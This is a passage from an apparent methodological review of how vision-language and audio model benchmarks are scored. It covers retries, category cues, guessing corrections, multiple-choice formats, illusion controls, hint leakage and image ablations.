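| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 27.5% | 21.9–65.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9% | 22.9% | 21.3–63.9% |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4% | 26.0% | 19.5–58.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2% | 15.3% | 15.4–46.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2% | 13.0% | 14.1–42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2% | 10.7% | 12.4–37.2% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 32.4% | 8.4% | 10.8–32.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0% | 4.6% | 8.0–24.0% |

These ranges all overlap. It is unlikely that GLM-4.6V would really match GPT-6 Astra with one attempt, but the published numbers cannot exclude it.

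Guessing also affects some questions far more than others. One asks whether a cartoon fox is looking left, right, up, down or toward the observer. The wording doesn't give the answer away, so the question passes the text-only check, but random guesses would hit the answer within three tries 49% of the time. Another question asks how many rings share a colour. The answer is 106, which three random guesses would almost never hit.

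The answers to these two questions also show why extra attempts often fail. Su and colleagues print the replies of four models, including GPT-6 Astra. All four said the fox was looking "toward the observer" on all three attempts, probably because its head faces forward although its eyes look left. All four also read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. More attempts would be unlikely to correct such consistent errors. On the rings, GPT-6 Astra's answers varied widely (56, 78 and 121), with no sign that it could settle on the right number. A lucky correct answer on the fourth or fifth try would not show that it can count them.

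In an earlier round of tests, before an update to the GPT-6 Astra results, all eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 questions on all three attempts. These included 81 of the 131 counting questions (61.8%). Twenty-four misses across eight models are better evidence of a shared weakness than 24 misses by one model, because different models are less likely to share a quirk of sampling. The misses could still have a common cause other than perception, and Su and colleagues list task interpretation, answer format and errors by the judging model as possible causes.

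### What an average over three runs leaves out

*PerceptionBench*, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a similar aim but a different scoring rule. To build it, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced models' wrong answers on 42 existing benchmarks back to the first mistake in each response. They used these mistakes to define ten basic perceptual abilities and wrote 3,000 questions that each test one of them. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60%. On average, the models were weakest at avoiding perception-related hallucination, meaning answers that the image does not support.

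Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) gives scores averaged over three runs, with no credit for a single lucky success:

| Model | PerceptionBench, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.2% |

An average like this is a steadier estimate of the single-attempt score. GPT-5.6 Sol leads this table with 59.7%, yet it scored 37.2% on HumanSightBench, which counted a question as correct if any of three attempts succeeded. The two teams may have run the model with different settings, but the choice of questions can matter more than the number of attempts.

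Like any single-attempt score, though, the average does not show whether a model gets the same questions right each time. Publishing the any-of-three and all-of-three scores beside it would show this without further runs.

### Success that does not repeat

ZeroBench reports both kinds of score. It has 100 handmade questions that usually combine several visual steps. For one question, a model must count the dumbbells in a picture, add up the weights of those between 5 and 15 pounds, count the kettlebells, add up their weights, and then sum all four results.

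The ZeroBench project page lists results for 20 models from the benchmark's release in 2025. Every model scored zero with one greedy answer per question. With five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, most models solved between one and three questions, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved seven. No model answered any question correctly in all five samples.

The initial score of zero was partly a result of how the questions were chosen. *ZeroBench*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes selecting questions to be "impossible" for the leading models of the time. This kind of selection removes questions where the right answer is a model's first choice but can leave those where it is the second or third. Scores should therefore rise somewhat with extra attempts, and the rise reflects how the questions were chosen more than any hidden ability in the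 models.

Over the following year, the total number of models tested grew to 46. The best any-of-five score reached 19% and the best all-of-five score 6%. Even if two different models set these records, the model that solved 19 questions got at most six of them right every time, so it missed at least 13 of them at least once. A model with the same chance on every question would need about a 4% chance per attempt to score 19% with five attempts, and it would almost never get any question right five times in a row. The top models had therefore become reliable on a few questions while still answering others correctly only some of the time.

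*Kimi K3* reports newer any-of-five scores but no all-of-five scores. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 23%. With the same five attempts and the ability to run Python code, Kimi K3 scored 41% and Claude Fable 5 scored 46%. A tool that lets a model process the image or check its arithmetic may therefore raise scores much more than a few more attempts would. The test then also measures the model with software rather than the model alone.

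Erratic success on questions like these may reflect partial ability rather than luck. Suppose a question requires four separate readings and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will get the whole answer right in 24% of attempts. Given five attempts, it will succeed at least once 75% of the time, but it will succeed on all five less than 0.1% of the time. The model has some ability to make each reading, but requiring all four in one answer makes it look much weaker. ZeroBench therefore includes 334 subquestions that test the steps separately. In 2025, when every model scored zero on the main questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 answered about 24% of the subquestions correctly.

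In *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis ran each of 161 tasks about scientific images three times and gave the models tools for running code and inspecting the images. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%, and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Models solved similar numbers of tasks when one success in three was enough (pass@3), but the top scorers repeated their successes far more often, so pass@3 alone would have hidden most of the difference between models. The less consistent models' successes are still evidence that they have the ability, as long as the answers are hard to guess.

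## Does naming the category help a model see, or help it guess?

A category cue can help by making clear which of several correct readings the evaluator wants. For example, a model told that the valley photograph hides a word may stop describing the village and look for letters. But the cue also rules out most possible answers, so a model that detects only hills can guess "hope" or "love" and sometimes be right. Both effects raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

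A cue can also give away the answer. In the *MooneyMaker* (2026) experiment, people said what they saw in Mooney images before and after looking at the original photographs. Mooney images are photographs reduced to pure black and white, and people often can't interpret them without prior knowledge. Once people have seen the original, a correct name no longer shows that they could recognise the object from the black and white version alone. Models get the same kind of help in *SemVink* (2025), where the follow-up question names the hidden word and is about whether it is there, so a model that always says yes would pass.

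### Chance under a cue and several attempts

Suppose a picture shows one of 19 kinds of animal and the model can't make it out. A random guess is right 5.3% of the time (1/19), and a list of five different guesses contains the right kind 26.3% of the time (5/19). Without the cue, the answer might be any of 1,000 things:

| | One guess | Five different guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, 1,000 possible answers | 0.1% | 0.5% |
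| "An animal", 19 possible answers | 5.3% | 26.3% |

For a model that sees nothing, the cue alone adds about 5 points and the extra guesses alone add 0.4. Together they add 26, because the cue lets each guess cover a nineteenth of the possibilities instead of a thousandth. So an evaluator can't correct for guessing by calculating the two effects separately and adding them.

The mistake can be large. Suppose a model names the right animal in 40% of pictures when given the cue and five guesses. The five-guess chance level is 26.3%, so the formula (S − g)/(1 − g) puts the share it recognised at 19%. Using the single-guess level of 5.3% instead would raise that estimate to 37%.

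*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these 19 kinds of animal in a real test, and some appear more often than others. Of its 800 source photographs, 64 show pandas and 25 show lions. Anyone who knew this could score 8% by answering "panda" every time, or 34% by listing the five most common kinds. A model that knows only that the answer is an animal might score much lower than 5.3%, because dogs and cats, two obvious guesses, are not among the 19. A run without the picture should therefore use the cued question.

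### The cues in GestaltBench

GestaltBench tests whether VLMs can combine scattered parts into a whole, an ability studied in Gestalt psychology. It has 2,813 pictures in 12 task families, plus 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison. Pu and colleagues showed each picture to 11 VLMs once. The models averaged 18.68% across the 12 families and 78.39% on the ordinary photographs. The best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69% across the 12 families. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of 120 pictures.

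| Task | Average of 11 VLMs | Best VLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text with strokes missing | 28.6% | 78.1% | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one glyph, easier | 0.2% | 1.0% | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one glyph, harder | 1.2% | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Animal drawn in text characters | 14.5% | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Animal in black and white patches | 76.6% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| Colour-vision plate | 23.9% | 46.6% | 65.7% |
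| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 30.1% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Mirrored text | 29.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Abstract portrait of a known person | 3.2% | 7.9% | 57.1% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 4.6% | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 10.0% | 17.5% | 88.6% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 2.4% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

The best model beat the human average in four families, but each human average comes from only 35 answers. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the scores are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-4o named 47% of the animals drawn in text characters, and GPT-5.5 named 1%.

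The ordinary photographs are an inexact comparison. Six models scored higher on the black and white patches than on the photographs they were made from. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture makes the animal's shape easier to isolate. Selection could also explain the higher scores, because people had screened the patch pictures and kept only 306 of 800.

The paper contradicts itself about how much help the models received. According to its description of the protocol, the models described each picture without task-specific hints, but its experimental settings mention a hint that names only the type of target, such as an animal. The prompts printed in the appendix contain more than either account suggests. Each one explains how the picture was made, asks for a particular type of answer, and ends with "Describe the image in detail." The prompt for hidden words explains that the scene's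 elements also form letters at a large scale, and tells the model to view the image as if from a distance or while squinting.

So a missing category cue can't explain the low scores on hidden words and animals. But GestaltBench doesn't show how much the cue helped, because Pu and colleagues report no run without it.

The closing request for a detailed description may have worked against the cue. In one printed example, the word "Faith" appears as white ornaments on a park bench. GLM-5V-Turbo is prompted to say which English word is in the image and then to give a detailed description. It describes the bench and its "ornate objects" but doesn't name a word. It may have failed to see the word, or it may have followed only the second instruction.

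In a smaller test, Pu and colleagues gave three models the same 60 pictures and questions as two of the participants, and scored everyone by the same rules. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%, while the two people averaged 66.67%. Each model scored within about three points of its average on the full benchmark. This suggests that the wording of the prompts wasn't the main problem, although the test had only about five pictures per family.

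### Several guesses in one description

A GestaltBench answer can run to 1,024 tokens, and an animal picture counts as solved if the correct animal is named anywhere in it. "This could be a goat, a sheep or a deer" would be marked correct for a picture of any of the three. Pu and colleagues allowed no retries, but a single attempt can still contain an N-best list. "This is not a cow" would also pass if the picture showed a cow. The rule for hidden words is stricter because the model must identify the word as text in the image.

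*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) has a better rule for scoring answers that name the person, place or other entity in a picture. A judging model records the final answer and, separately, whether the correct entity appears anywhere in the response, even as a rejected candidate. Reporting both would show how much of a score came from extra guesses.

The models in GestaltBench seem to have gained little from the lenient rule. The hidden animals are split equally among six kinds, so always answering "cat" would score 16.7%, more than three times the best model's 5.03%. The models evidently weren't filling their descriptions with likely animals. Pu and colleagues found that the descriptions matched the style of the visible scene over 91% of the time. On hidden words, always answering "hope" would score about 5%, and eight of the 11 models scored lower.

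Pu and colleagues also ran a small test in which the solver is told the target but can't easily guess the answer. The solver sees nine pictures and must select every one that contains, for example, a hidden zebra. A random selection has a 1 in 511 chance of being right. On 16 such puzzles, seven people averaged 66.07% correct and three models averaged 20.83%. The models solved only puzzles made of black and white patches, and none with hidden words, hidden animals or animals drawn in text characters.

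The puzzles require a perfect selection, which could hide partial ability. Pu and colleagues therefore also report F1, which combines the share of selected pictures that were right with the share of right pictures that the solver selected. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.405 to 0.484. A program that selected all nine pictures every time would get about 0.5, so the scores show little sign of partial ability. Sixteen puzzles are too few for firm conclusions, but the design is good for separating the two effects of a cue.

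### The same question with and without a category

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) compared cued and uncued questions in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, although they mainly studied how a model represents words and images internally. They recorded the numbers that represent a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3, then adjusted a plain grey image until its representation at that layer resembled the word's. If the model represents words and images in similar ways, the resulting image should look like Jupiter.

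To check, they showed each image to GPT-5 and collected ten one-word answers to each of two questions. One asked "What is in the image if you had to guess?" The other named a category, as in "What animal is in the image". These are the approximate results for images made from layer 1:

| Category | Words tested | No category named | Category named | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 45% | over 50% | 10% |
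| Activities | 10 | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Seasons | 4 | near 0% | 70% | 25% |
| Celebrations | 6 | near 0% | 30% | 17% |

The last column shows the score a model would get by giving one of the tested words every time. Wybitul and colleagues call chance negligible because there are dozens or hundreds of possible animals, cities or emotions. This is reasonable for animals but wrong for seasons, since a model that guesses a season without using the image will be right a quarter of the time on average. The usual correction for guessing lowers the seasons score from 70% to 60%. It lowers the celebrations score from 30% to 16% if GPT-5 guessed only among the six tested. With so few words, one unusually clear image can also change the result a lot.

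Blind guessing still can't account for most of the rise in the score for seasons. If GPT-5 had just guessed a season whenever the question asked for one, it would have scored about 25% in every layer. But images made from layers 15 and 20 were much harder to recognise in nearly every category that had done well, even with the category named. In layers 25 and 30, only animals, celebrations and cities partly recovered.

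The uncued question was also a poor test for seasons. Someone who sees orange leaves and has to say in one word what is in the image will probably say "leaves" rather than "autumn". An animal's name is a natural answer to the same question, and animals gained the least from the cue. Much of the improvement for seasons may therefore come from GPT-5 being told what kind of answer to give.

Partial information also distorts the correction more in a small category. If GPT-5 could tell only warm colours from cold, and this narrowed the choice to two seasons, it would guess right half the time, and its corrected score would imply that it recognised a third of the images. A clue that halved a list of 100 animals would raise the score far less, because 50 would remain.

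An evaluator can test whether a cued answer depends on the picture by pairing the cue with a picture it doesn't fit. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the LLaVA family to list the animals in the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Adding cues such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" made the models more likely to report a rabbit. When the picture showed only a duck, the same cues produced almost no rabbits. The cues influenced which of the drawing's two readings the models reported, but did not create an answer by themselves.

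A plain duck is an easy control, though, because it clearly contradicts the cue, while a vague picture might not. A stricter control for the synthesised seasons would be to ask GPT-5 for the season in the spring, summer and winter images and count the "autumn" answers.

### Naming the skill or the theme of a puzzle

A rebus puzzle represents a phrase through pictures, letters and their arrangement. The word "water" in a downward curve, for example, means "waterfall". In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models on 432 English puzzles with open answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 54.56% under exact matching. Expert solvers scored 76.4%, while non-experts, some of them not native English speakers, scored between 16.4% and 37.23%. *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026) introduced a larger open-answer set of 1,164 puzzles.

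Lee and colleagues labelled each puzzle with the skills it requires, such as spatial reasoning or wordplay, and put these labels in the prompt. In a separate test they added one solved example. Neither did much:

| Model | No help | Skills named | One solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.16% | 49.77% | 45.83% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 20.79% | 19.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.28% | 7.93% | not tested |
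| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.01% | not tested | 3.43% |

All of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is about five points either way for o4-mini. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may already be able to identify the kind of reasoning a puzzle needs but not carry it out. That may be right, but the labels were also a weak cue. The two most common were text recognition, for 340 of the 432 puzzles, and image recognition, for 301. Anyone can see that a puzzle contains words or pictures. The labels also don't specify what kind of phrase the answer is, so they hardly reduce the number of possible answers.

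Movva (2025), in *Reasoning Riddles*, gave models a more informative cue on 221 puzzles. The prompt named both the type of reasoning and the theme of the answer, such as food, films or proverbs. This added less than one point for o3, about five for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 for Claude Opus 4, compared with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the solution. The theme may have helped the Claude models by ruling out answers, but they may also have benefited from writing more, because the cued prompt produced explanations two to three times as long. A run with the wrong theme, or with equally long explanations and no theme, would help separate these possible effects.

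More attempts helped too. In another test, Lee and colleagues told each model when its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Even the weakest models improved noticeably before levelling off. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since few blind guesses would get a whole phrase right. But the scoring might account for some of the gain, because the retries used exact matching. In the main test, o4-mini scored 48.16% with exact matching and 55.62% with a judging model that accepted small differences. Some models may therefore have seen the solution on the first attempt and used a retry to change the wording.

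Better perception might not have helped much with these puzzles. When Lee and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, o4-mini still solved 41.09% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 16.01%. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and was told not to guess the answer. The models could solve most of the puzzles within their ability without seeing the pictures, so a low score is weak evidence of poor vision.

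### From open questions to multiple choice

Multiple choice is the strongest category cue, because the right answer is printed in the question. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured what this does to scores on ImageNet. They used three formats:

- In the open format, the model answers freely after seeing a few examples of the level of detail wanted. Software then matches its answer to the ImageNet category closest in meaning.
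- In the closed format, the prompt lists all 1,000 categories and the model must choose one.
- In the multiple-choice format, the model chooses among four categories.

The wrong options in multiple choice were either random or hard. Kisel and colleagues took the hard ones from the categories that a strong image classifier most often confuses with the right one. The open scores below come from 31,250 pictures and the others from a sample of 625, all marked against the original labels. The figures for the three models besides GPT-4o are from the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*.

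| Model | Four options, random | Four options, hard | 1,000 options | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 42.6% | 62.0% |

With random options, the four models look equally good and nearly perfect. With all 1,000 categories, they are up to 32 points apart.

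Luck explains very little of this. Correcting for the 25% chance level lowers GPT-4o's score from 99.6% to 99.5% with random options, and from 90.7% to 87.5% with hard ones. The main difference is how precisely the model must see. Recognising any sort of keyboard is enough to pick out a computer keyboard from a panda, a canoe and a teapot, but not when the other options include a typewriter keyboard and a laptop.

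A list can therefore help a model that sees part of the answer, even when the list is much longer. Lee and colleagues had several simple image-text matching models rank all 432 rebus answers for each puzzle. The best of these models ranked the right answer first for 32.2% of puzzles, where chance would give 0.2%. GPT-4o, which had to produce the phrase itself, answered 18.75% correctly. A matching model that recognizes the word "water" in a picture needs only to find an answer on the list that contains it, so scores from a closed list and an open question measure different abilities, even on the same pictures.

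Naming the possible answers can also lower a score. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better with no list than with 1,000 options. One reason is that the models sometimes gave answers that weren't on the list, which counted as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of the pictures. When Kisel and colleagues matched these answers to the closest category, LLaVA-OneVision's score on the full set of pictures rose from 43.4% to 52.7%, still below its 62.0% with no list. The length of the prompt may also have lowered the scores.

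The answer format also affects scores. In one test, Kisel and colleagues numbered the 1,000 categories and asked for the number instead of the name. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 74.2% to 70.2%. The pictures and possible answers were the same in both versions, so LLaVA-OneVision's 35-point drop reflects trouble with the numbered list rather than with seeing.

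## What do clearer questions, worked examples and stated facts add?

Besides naming the category, a prompt for the valley photograph might explain that the question is about the hills rather than the village, show a solved example, or point to the ridges that form the letters. If it described the shape of every ridge, the model could put the letters together without examining the photograph. Any of these additions could turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the evaluator needs to know what the model still had to do itself.

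### What is there and how it looks

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but the one whose fins splay outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it. A model that picks the first line may be unable to compare lengths, or it may be reporting how the figure looks to people. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested this by asking about the same drawings at eight levels of instruction:

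| Level | Prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| −1 | States falsely that one line is slightly longer, then asks which looks longer |
| 0 | Asks which line looks longer |
| 1 | Adds a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Asks which line is actually longer |
| 3 | Says that the figure is an illusion, then asks which line looks longer |
| 4 | Says that it is an illusion of length |
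| 5 | Gives the illusion's name |
| 6 | States that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer |

Watanabe drew 25 classical illusions in 300 images and asked each question in three wordings, 16 times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered both with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer), giving 460,800 answers in total.

Changing "looks" to "is" made by far the largest difference. At level 2, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with it. At level 6, where the prompt stated the truth but then asked about appearance, Sonnet again gave the illusion answer 87% to 89% of the time and Haiku 71% to 81%. Naming the illusion or its kind did not reduce illusion answers either. The only other addition that helped was the warning at level 1.

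The models could also see real differences. When the lines in drawings without the illusion differed in length by 10%, Sonnet picked the correct side at least 99% of the time. An evaluator who asked which line looks longer, with "same" in the answer key, would therefore have recorded many failures unrelated to the models' ability to compare lengths. Extra attempts would not have exposed the mistake, because the models were consistently answering a different question from the one the answer key was written for.

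### Reversed images and control images

A high share of illusion answers doesn't prove that the drawing caused them. A model that always says "top" will give the illusion answer whenever the illusion favours the top line. Watanabe therefore drew a reversed version of each figure. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, the reversal moves the illusion to the other side. The measure D then counts only the answers that name a side:

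D = illusion-side answers ÷ (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

Suppose a model sees 100 normal drawings in which the top line should look longer and 100 reversed ones in which the bottom line should. If it always says "top", it gives 100 illusion-side answers and 100 other-side answers, so D is 0.5. If it always follows the fins, D is 1. The calculation excludes answers of "same", so D doesn't measure how often the model names a side, and it becomes unreliable when few answers name a side.

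At level 6, D was 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking but 0.55 for Haiku without thinking. So Haiku's many illusion answers on these figures came mostly from something other than the drawing, such as a preference for one side.

D is also limited because a model could score 1 by recognising the fins and recalling which line people usually pick, without the lines looking unequal to it in any sense. Watanabe accepts that the results can't distinguish an effect like human illusion from learned knowledge of how people describe these figures.

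The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, where reversal doesn't change the expected answer. For these, Watanabe compared the illusion with a control image that keeps the overall figure but removes whatever causes the effect. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, people see the notches in three discs as the corners of a triangle that isn't drawn. The control turns the notches outwards, so the triangle disappears. The models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also said that control versions of two apparently moving patterns moved or shimmered, in 94% to 100% of answers. A test without these controls would have counted such answers as seeing the illusion, when the models had probably just recognised a famous figure.

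Recognition and perception can occur together. In the rotating snakes, a still picture that seems to turn, the order of light and dark patches determines which way it seems to turn. The models said that the control image rotated too, although people don't see it move. But when Sonnet with thinking had to name the direction in the real illusions, it followed the patches almost perfectly, with a D of 0.99. Haiku named the same direction whatever the order of the patches.

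Controls also matter for interpreting the false statements at level −1, which always favoured the side opposite the illusion. On the illusion images, over 80% of the answers that named a side contradicted the prompt and chose the illusion side. This suggests that the illusion influenced Sonnet, because on the control images Sonnet usually named whichever side the prompt had called longer. Haiku without thinking usually contradicted the prompt on the control images too, apparently because it took the words "even so" as a hint that the statement was misleading. This habit alone would have pushed Haiku towards the illusion answer.

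Pairs of images are just as useful for checking an instruction that seems to work. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on classic illusions and on altered versions with a different correct answer. GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the originals but 4.5% of the altered images. On the size illusions, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on the altered images by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84 points.

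Sun and colleagues take the rise as evidence of a visual ability that memorised answers had suppressed. They may be partly right, but a model that just switched its answers from "same" to "different" would show much the same change in scores. An evaluator who tested only the altered images would have reported a 64-point gain from an instruction that lowered the average over the two sets by about 10 points.

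### A rule first, then the observations

Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, tested what happens when a model gets the solution in pieces. Each of their 201 multiple-choice questions has a sound clip, a general rule and a sentence stating what a careful listener would need to hear. One question asks how fast a car was going as it passed a microphone. An approaching engine sounds higher than a departing one, which is the Doppler effect. With f₀ for the engine's own frequency, c for the speed of sound (about 343 metres per second) and v for the car's speed, the two frequencies at the microphone are

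f_a = f₀c/(c − v) on approach, and f_r = f₀c/(c + v) afterwards.

Dividing the first by the second removes f₀, which the listener doesn't know, and leaves f_a/f_r = (c + v)/(c − v). Solving for the speed gives

v = c(f_a − f_r)/(f_a + f_r)

Suppose the tone falls from 210 to 190 hertz. Then the car's speed, v, is 343 × 20/400, or 17.2 metres per second, which is about 62 km/h. A model that hears the first tone as 205 hertz instead gets 47 km/h. The arithmetic is easy given the two frequencies, but small errors in hearing them change the answer a lot. Wei and colleagues took the correct answer from the car's cruise control, so it didn't depend on their own measurement of the sound.

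They tested one model, Gemini-3.8-flash, once on each question under four conditions:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question and sound | 29.3% |
| Question, sound and rule | 31.3% |
| Question, sound, rule and observations in text | 98.5% |
| Question and rule, without the sound | 23.9% |

Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The score without the sound was close to that, which suggests that the questions and rules didn't reveal the answers overall. The unaided score was also close to 25%, which was within its margin of error, so the model was getting very little usable information from these recordings.

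Supplying the rule added two points because the model's errors seldom came from not knowing it. When asked separately for the rules, the model stated 10 of the 18 correctly, and supplying those 10 made no net difference to its score. On questions about five rules that it recalled incompletely, supplying the rule added 12 points.

The jump to 98.5% shows that the model could apply the rule once it had the frequencies, so its difficulty was in getting them from the sound. The jump isn't evidence that the model can hear the frequencies, because the third condition turns the car question into a written arithmetic problem that a model could solve while ignoring the recording. An evaluator who reported 98.5% as the model's listening score "with context" would be reporting an arithmetic score.

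Getting the frequencies from the sound takes several steps, and a model could fail at any of them. Wei and colleagues discuss SonicBench, a test in which small classifiers trained on a model's audio encoder recovered properties such as pitch and loudness with at least 60% accuracy, even where the model answered at chance. The encoder had therefore kept some of the information, which was lost later. AuDiR can't distinguish this kind of later loss from a failure of the encoder to pick up the tone.

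### How far the labels can be trusted

Wei and colleagues label each question by the first of the three conditions with sound in which the model answers correctly. They labelled 59 questions "capable", 20 "missing knowledge" and 122 "failed perception". No question received the fourth label, "failed application", which is for questions the model gets wrong in all three conditions. The researchers warn that the labels describe how the model responded to help and do not identify a cause inside the model.

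Guessing is one good reason for the warning, since luck alone would put about 50 of the 201 four-option questions in the "capable" group. The "missing knowledge" label is even less reliable. The rule turned 20 wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 16 right answers into wrong ones. Random variation in the answers could produce similar numbers even if the rule had no real effect. Running each condition several times would show which changes were repeatable.

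The labels also depend on the quality of the text. In earlier versions of the benchmark, some observations named the answer, so the model had nothing left to apply. Others gave the number of sounds in a clip but not its length, so the model couldn't calculate a rate without listening. Software wrote the current observations, and a second measurement method disagreed with 18 of the 97 it could check. Nobody has yet tested whether people can hear what the observations describe.

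The model may not need the stated rule for some questions. It was supposed to identify a vowel by hearing two resonant frequencies and looking them up in a chart, yet it answered 10 of the 12 vowel questions correctly without help. It may have recognised the vowel directly, as people do. The method also works only where a sentence can state what there is to hear, which leaves out much of what makes one voice or instrument sound different from another.

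### Pointing at the evidence

A hint about where to look is more specific than a general rule but less complete than a full description. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to write such hints for larger ones. The small model receives the picture and the question and writes up to three short sentences without stating the answer. The larger model then receives the same picture and question with the hint in front.

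In one photograph, three people sit in a red vehicle marked with the name of a fire department. Claude 4.5 Haiku chose "firefighters" when asked who they are. It then received a hint to check for uniforms or helmets as opposed to "casual summer clothes and sunglasses", and to look at the people rather than the writing on the truck. With the hint, Haiku chose the correct answer, "visitors".

To train the hint writer, Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 write hints for questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday photographs. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions not to reveal it. They then trained the hint writer on hints that had corrected a wrong answer or left a right one intact. Further training rewarded it for correcting wrong answers and penalised it for hints that turned right answers wrong.

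On 1,145 new A-OKVQA questions, the hints raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 78.3% to 84.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 82.9% to 90.6% and GPT-5 Nano's from 84.4% to 88.1%. These are small models from 2025, but the hints also raised the score of a larger model, GPT-5.2, from 77.2% to 83.4% on RealWorldQA, a set of mostly driving scenes.

A second attempt alone can't explain the improvement. The three small models corrected 6% to 16% of their wrong answers when Hou and colleagues asked again without a hint, and 46% to 62% when they gave one. A general instruction to inspect the relevant regions changed the scores by −2.0 to +2.6 points. Hints written for a different picture left all three models at or below their original scores, so the hints had to fit the picture to help.

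But a hint that fits the picture may also give away what is in it. "Casual summer clothes and sunglasses" tells the reader to check the clothing, and also suggests rather strongly what the people are wearing. Hou and colleagues therefore gave the models the question, the options and the hint without the picture. The table compares how many points the hint added with and without it:

| Question set | Haiku, with / without picture | Flash Lite, with / without picture | GPT-5 Nano, with / without picture |
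|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 6.0 / 2.4 | 7.7 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| VCR | 3.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 0.9 | 5.7 / −0.9 |
| Visual7W | 9.7 / 3.5 | 9.8 / 6.3 | 4.2 / 1.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 6.4 / 4.1 | 11.5 / 3.0 | 5.6 / −1.1 |

On average, the hint added 6.6 points with the picture and 2.4 without it. Hou and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't account for most of the gains, and stress that the models scored 24 to 44 points lower without the picture. That gap is weak support for their conclusion, because models would be expected to do better when they can see the picture. The relevant comparison is between the hint's gains with and without the picture, and these are equal for GPT-5 Nano on A-OKVQA.

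Equal gains don't prove that the whole improvement was leakage. Without the picture, GPT-5 Nano got about half the questions wrong, so a slight hint had many more errors to correct than it did with the picture. Some of those errors may have been on questions the model could already answer from the picture. A better check would take only the questions a model got wrong with the picture and count how many the hint corrects when the picture is missing.

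Hou and colleagues found little sign of leakage in their other checks. They read 100 hints, and none revealed the answer. When the hint writer's answer was wrong, the larger models chose that wrong answer no more often than they had without a hint. So the hints probably helped the models use the picture but also leaked some information about the answer.

### Removing the right part of the picture

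A test without the picture shows whether the text alone is enough, but not whether the model used the relevant part of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing visual evidence in POPE, which asks whether an object is present. With no picture, the models tested scored close to chance, so POPE would pass this simple leakage test.

They then used only pictures that contained the object in question. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes for 96% of the originals, 90% after they blacked out the object, and 74% after they blacked out a rectangle around it. Some of the yes answers for blacked-out objects may be reasonable, because a black shape can keep a recognisable outline. In a stricter test, Lan and colleagues replaced the object with something unrelated. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, presumably because the rest of the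 scene suggested the missing object.

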